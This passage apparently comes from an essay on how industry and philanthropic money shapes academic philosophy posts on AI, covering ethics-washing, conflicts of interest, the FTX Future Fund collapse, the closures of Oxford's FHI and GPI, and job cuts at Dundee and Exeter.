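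*When There's no Fun in Funding*, by Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, explains how ethics-washing could affect university posts. It describes a PhD student whose job is to recommend responsible uses of AI in a project with a large technology firm and government representatives. He is told at the start that the team will put his recommendations directly into practice, but his colleagues challenge them, set them aside or ignore them. The paper also warns that a company may sponsor a chair because it expects a particular problem to become public, and that applicants would have no way of knowing this. The chair could serve the company's purpose even if the candidates were honest and the research was excellent.

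Herzog and colleagues distinguish this from steering, in which a funder influences the questions that researchers ask. For example, someone paid to study accountability in self-driving cars may never ask whether cities need such cars. Steering seems the more likely risk in gifts like Facebook's, because it requires no dishonesty and can happen even if the company never interferes after the first payment.

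Publicly funded projects can also create posts for show. Paula Boddington recalled in a comment that she had taken a job on the ethics of an EU-funded genomics project almost 20 years earlier. The research was already under way when she arrived, and she spent three years making up things to do. She believes the post existed because it improved the project's chances of winning its grant.

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind is known to have replied directly to Harcourt, but people close to the companies have answered the general charge. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, told Observer that the companies were "hiring good people" who probe the issues, not just people suited to public relations. He taught Shevlin when Shevlin was a doctoral student, so he is not a neutral judge. His point also doesn't address the main worry, since Herzog and colleagues think able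 and sincere people can serve as decoration too.

A better test is what the philosophers can do inside the company. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade argue in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* that an ethics office with real organizational power is more than symbolic. Askell's work on Claude's constitution does well on this test because the document affects how Claude responds to users. Gabriel told *The Economist* that efforts to teach models humility had reduced their false statements across the industry, but he works in that industry and his claim is hard to check. According to Afisha Daily's summary, some experts said that earlier company ethics boards were often for show and that businesses still put speed and sales first.

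The power to write a document is also different from the power to stop a product. The strongest evidence that philosophers can stop a product would be a case in which a staff philosopher delayed a release, and none has come up in this debate. Keohane offered a weaker example to *The Irish Times*, as the University of Dundee (2026) reported. Anthropic refused to let the American government use Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, and Anthropic sued. Keohane took this as a sign that written values can meet real pressure, although he also said that "anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it". The refusal shows that Anthropic was willing to make a sacrifice for a principle, but it doesn't show that the philosophers made the decision.

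Working for an AI company can also give philosophers a financial reason to bias their judgment. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith said that he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving the company and with its shares losing value, but he still recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking shares at all, since he might conclude that a model was unsafe to release and could lose a great deal of money by saying so. A tenured professor who reached the same conclusion would keep the same salary, which is a good reason to want some philosophers of AI in permanent university posts, whatever one thinks of the company ones.

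In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Victor Kumar, who is enthusiastic about AI and takes no money from the industry, says he thinks the concern about company influence is exaggerated. He accepts that authors should disclose company funding. But he argues that the great majority of work in AI ethics is already critical of AI, partly because journals and grant committees reward people who find problems, so a few philosophers with company money would make the field a little more balanced. He disclosed that the John Templeton Foundation supported his essay.

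Callender replied that a small minority can do great damage, noting that a handful of industry-backed scientists had a large effect on public debate about tobacco even though public and nonprofit money paid for most of the research linking it to lung cancer. Kumar answered that professional and social pressures in philosophy are stronger and push the other way. Neither has measured how much company money changes what philosophers write. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because a biased study's faults can be hidden in its data, while readers of a philosophy paper can check each step of the argument. But as Kumar concedes, they can't easily see which questions and objections the author left out.

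Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, asked whether disclosure would lead to stricter rules, such as journals refusing to review industry-funded papers. Callender said that he and O'Connor wanted only transparency, and that there were steps between disclosure and refusal. The University of California, for example, can accept tobacco money, but an offer triggers a special review. A university could review a gift from an AI company in the same way and publish the terms before advertising the post it funds, so that applicants would know who was paying and on what conditions.

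## What happened to posts when the funding ended

Published terms would not have protected the academics who relied on the FTX Future Fund, because the donor collapsed. The fund belonged to the philanthropic arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It opened in February 2022 to support work to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and it planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's team resigned the same day and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour its commitments.

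### The FTX grants

Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that at least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge, had won grants of more than $100,000 each from the FTX fund. Projects linked to universities received more than $13 million, about a tenth of the $132 million the fund had spent by June 2022.

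The only philosopher Howcroft identifies as losing a grant is Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The FTX fund had awarded him $158,000 to cover tuition of about £27,000 a year and a yearly stipend of £18,000, but had not paid any of it by November. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He found none, put his place on hold and left the next day. At the April 2023 exchange rate, the grant would have covered a little under three of the four years he expected the PhD to take, so he might have needed more money even if FTX had survived.

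The Center for AI Safety replaced its FTX money with a grant from Open Philanthropy within about three months of the collapse. Kettnaker had roughly as long to replace his, but he was a first-year student with no earlier grants to show a new donor.

Researchers who had already received their money risked having to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, creditors may be able to recover payments made in the 90 days before a filing, in this case after 13 August 2022. In February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received money from its bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and threatened legal action against those who refused. It did not mention the Future Fund specifically. One American beneficiary was trying to return more than $150,000. About a dozen recipients had contacted the lawyer Mark Felger, who said that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand.

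The University of Toronto was preparing to return an FTX grant of nearly US$500,000, according to The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*. The grant supported a platform for collecting academics' forecasts, so it probably wasn't paying philosophers. The number of philosophers who lost money or had to repay it is unconfirmed. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a leader of the effective altruism movement, was one of the five people who signed the FTX fund's resignation notice.

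### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford closed although donors were still willing to support it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding, a small part of the IT entrepreneur James Martin's gift of more than £70 million to Oxford, according to the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Later support came from the European Union, the reinsurance company Amlin and Elon Musk, who gave £1 million in 2015, according to The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. Open Philanthropy became the biggest donor. Researchers had temporary contracts and no duty to teach.

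With new grants, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lasted 19 years, more than six times as long as its first funding. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped it from raising money and hiring. The university occasionally relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiation, but by June 2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement. The number of posts left at the end is unconfirmed.

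A philanthropic funder offered to pay for a worldwide version of Jan Kulveit's COVID-19 forecasting project, but Oxford's procedures made the grant too hard to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more independence. FHI staff told Ough that the request was badly received.

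Bostrom says the university's stated reason for closing FHI was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. Oxford was vaguer in public, saying that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided on closure after doing so. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at FHI, blamed "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" in the institute's final report, quoted in Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*.

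Most of the detailed testimony comes from FHI's side, and the faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough. But some of FHI's own people also blamed the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his 2021 resignation letter to Bostrom, Owen Cotton-Barratt criticised him for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The final report also includes an acknowledgement that FHI may have needed to put more work into those relations, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*.

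The university's reason is at least plausible. FHI staff joked about a unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account. Faculty administrators presumably handled many of those emails too, and FHI had grown larger than the faculty. If Open Philanthropy's usual 10 percent limit on overhead applied at Oxford, the faculty received little money for the extra work.

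Some people suspected that an old email was the real reason FHI closed. In January 2023 Bostrom published and repudiated a 1996 message in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had influenced the closure and the university said no. The email cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the message became public, but it may have left FHI with fewer allies when the faculty decided about the contracts.

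### The Global Priorities Institute

Ough noted in November 2024 that another young institute, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. GPI was founded in 2018 to study how people can do the most good. He thought it "more academically legible" than FHI, meaning that its work looked more like ordinary academic research. GPI closed too, at the end of July 2025, and gave no reason in its closing notice.

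Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). It first recommended £2,410,953 over five years, according to its *Global Priorities Institute — General Support*. It then gave £2,065,000, probably in February 2023, followed by two more grants totalling £2,395,000. These four grants come to about £6.9 million, or nearly £1 million for each year that GPI existed. That would pay about 20 postdoctoral salaries a year at the top of the University of Edinburgh's scale, if none of it went on employer's contributions, events or other staff. Open Philanthropy also gave money in August 2022, so the total is higher.

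The four grants are worth about $8.7 million, enough to endow four American assistant professorships at average pay. They instead paid for a whole institute of philosophers, economists and psychologists for seven years.

Twelve of the staff marked on GPI's publication list appear to be philosophers, including MacAskill, Hilary Greaves, Christian Tarsney and Elliott Thornley. Eight of the twelve have papers in the sections on AI risk or digital minds. The number of posts lost in 2025 is unconfirmed, and it is not twelve, because some of these philosophers left before GPI closed.

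GPI may have closed for the same reason as FHI, since both belonged to one faculty. But GPI depended heavily on a single donor, and it would also have closed if Open Philanthropy had decided not to renew its funding. The staff may also have chosen to stop. Without a statement from the university, the donor or GPI's leaders, the closure is not good evidence about either money or university politics.

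The two best-known donors to this kind of work were also connected through Nick Beckstead. He investigated the five-year grant to GPI for Open Philanthropy and later joined the FTX Future Fund, where he was another of the five who resigned. An institute that took money from both donors would have depended on the judgment of some of the same people for both grants.

### Where the researchers went

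The table covers people whose later work is at least partly known, along with Thornley, a former fellow of the Center for AI Safety. The FHI entries date from 2024.

| Researcher | Institute | Work afterwards | University post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | FHI | Resigned from Oxford; continued his research and writing | None known |
| Toby Ord | FHI | AI governance at the Oxford Martin School | Yes; contract type unconfirmed |
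| Anders Sandberg | FHI | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research | Unconfirmed |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI | Co-founder of an AI safety start-up | None known |
| Eric Drexler | FHI | AI governance and strategy | Unconfirmed |
| Christian Tarsney | GPI | University of Texas at Austin, then University of Toronto | Assistant professor |
| Elliott Thornley | GPI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

All five from FHI kept working on similar questions after it closed, but none is known to have moved into a permanent philosophy post. Ord stayed at Oxford by joining a school that James Martin's money had also helped to create.

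Tarsney had left GPI well before it closed, and his job in Texas was with the Population Wellbeing Initiative, according to the Foresight Institute. This makes it somewhat less likely that the AI safety grant he helped lead there paid most of his salary.

GPI's closing notice lists 14 places at universities such as Stanford, Chicago and Zurich for people who had been through its predoctoral program in economics, but it has no equivalent list for the philosophers. The omission doesn't show how the philosophers fared, but someone considering such a job in philosophy would most want to know how many of them found places elsewhere.

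### Permanent posts at Dundee and Exeter

British universities can make even permanent staff redundant, and at Dundee the university's own finances created that risk. Its headcount fell by 675 between August 2024 and May 2026, and it still needed to save £20 million more a year, according to the University of Dundee's *Looking to the future*. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on cutting about 190 more jobs and suspending some degrees, notably in mathematics, languages and philosophy.

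Nothing suggests that the philosophers had done badly. In the petition *Save the philosophy programme at Dundee University*, supporters pointed out that *The Guardian* had recently ranked the programme first in Scotland for how much it improved students' results. The university attributed the crisis to "leadership and governance failures" for which staff bore no blame.

The petition drew almost 6,000 signatures, and Dundee's philosophy programme partly survived. Three joint honours degrees, which combine philosophy with art, English or psychology, will continue to recruit, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophy at Dundee Saved—In Part, For Now*. The single honours degree is not among them. Oisín Keohane noted in Times Higher Education that Amanda Askell completed that degree and eventually joined Anthropic.

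The degrees were saved, but it was still unclear how many philosophers would keep their jobs. The university reduced its planned cuts to the equivalent of 154 full-time posts, about half of them academic, according to the University of Dundee's *Update on change across the University* (2026). The local branch of the University and College Union, Dundee UCU (2026), said that on 25 August managers told up to 500 staff they were at risk of redundancy. After five weeks of strikes, the university paused compulsory redundancies until 5 November. Its new vice-chancellor wanted a settlement but warned that "uncertainty cannot continue forever", quoted in Times Higher Education's *Dundee strike action called off as compulsory redundancies paused* (2026).

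Six days later the university's rector, Maggie Chapman, said that going ahead with compulsory redundancies would be difficult because the Scottish Funding Council had withheld funding, according to The Jute Journal's *UoD Rector Raises Questions Over Need for Compulsory Redundancies* (2026). What happened after 5 November, and whether any philosopher lost a job, is unconfirmed.

In 2026 Exeter also proposed cutting around 150 roles, 115 of them in the faculty that covers humanities, arts and social sciences. One unnamed source thought that 5 of the 19 philosophy staff might eventually lose their jobs, according to Daily Nous' *Exeter’s Executive Board Proposes Massive Cuts; Petition Launched* (2026). Exeter's Leverhulme-funded postdoc is funded until August 2030, so until then their income may be safer than that of some permanent colleagues.

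A grant-funded post is still not the safer choice overall. Even if the source is right about Exeter, 14 of the 19 would stay, while the faculty at Oxford let every remaining FHI contract expire. Unlike permanent staff, postdocs have to find new money to stay even when nothing goes wrong.

### Whether any temporary post became permanent

No grant-funded philosophy post on AI is known to have become permanent at the university that hosted it. Tarsney and the Oakland University philosopher described earlier both got faculty posts by moving to other universities. There is also no known case in this field of a donor paying the first years of a tenure-track salary on condition that the university then take it over.

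FHI had the longest time to convert temporary posts into permanent ones. Sandberg joined in January 2006 and was still there 17 years later, but the institute employed its researchers on temporary contracts. Bostrom described the faculty's attitude to hiring as one in which a person teaches ancient philosophy for 40 years, retires, and is replaced by someone else who teaches it. He meant this as a criticism, but it also fairly describes how recurring money works. A department always needs someone to teach its courses, and FHI had deliberately freed its researchers from teaching. The same freedom made the New York University postdocs attractive, but it may make them harder to turn into permanent jobs.

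Some conversions could have been missed, because a university can sometimes change a contract without advertising a job, and PhilJobs would then have no record of it. The best evidence would be old staff lists showing that a grant-funded researcher later became a lecturer or assistant professor in the same department.

Academics who already have a permanent post can take temporary money with much less risk than recent PhDs, who have no post to take leave from. Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to run GPI and would return to teach each fall, or at least the first. She is an economist, but a philosopher with tenure could make the same arrangement.
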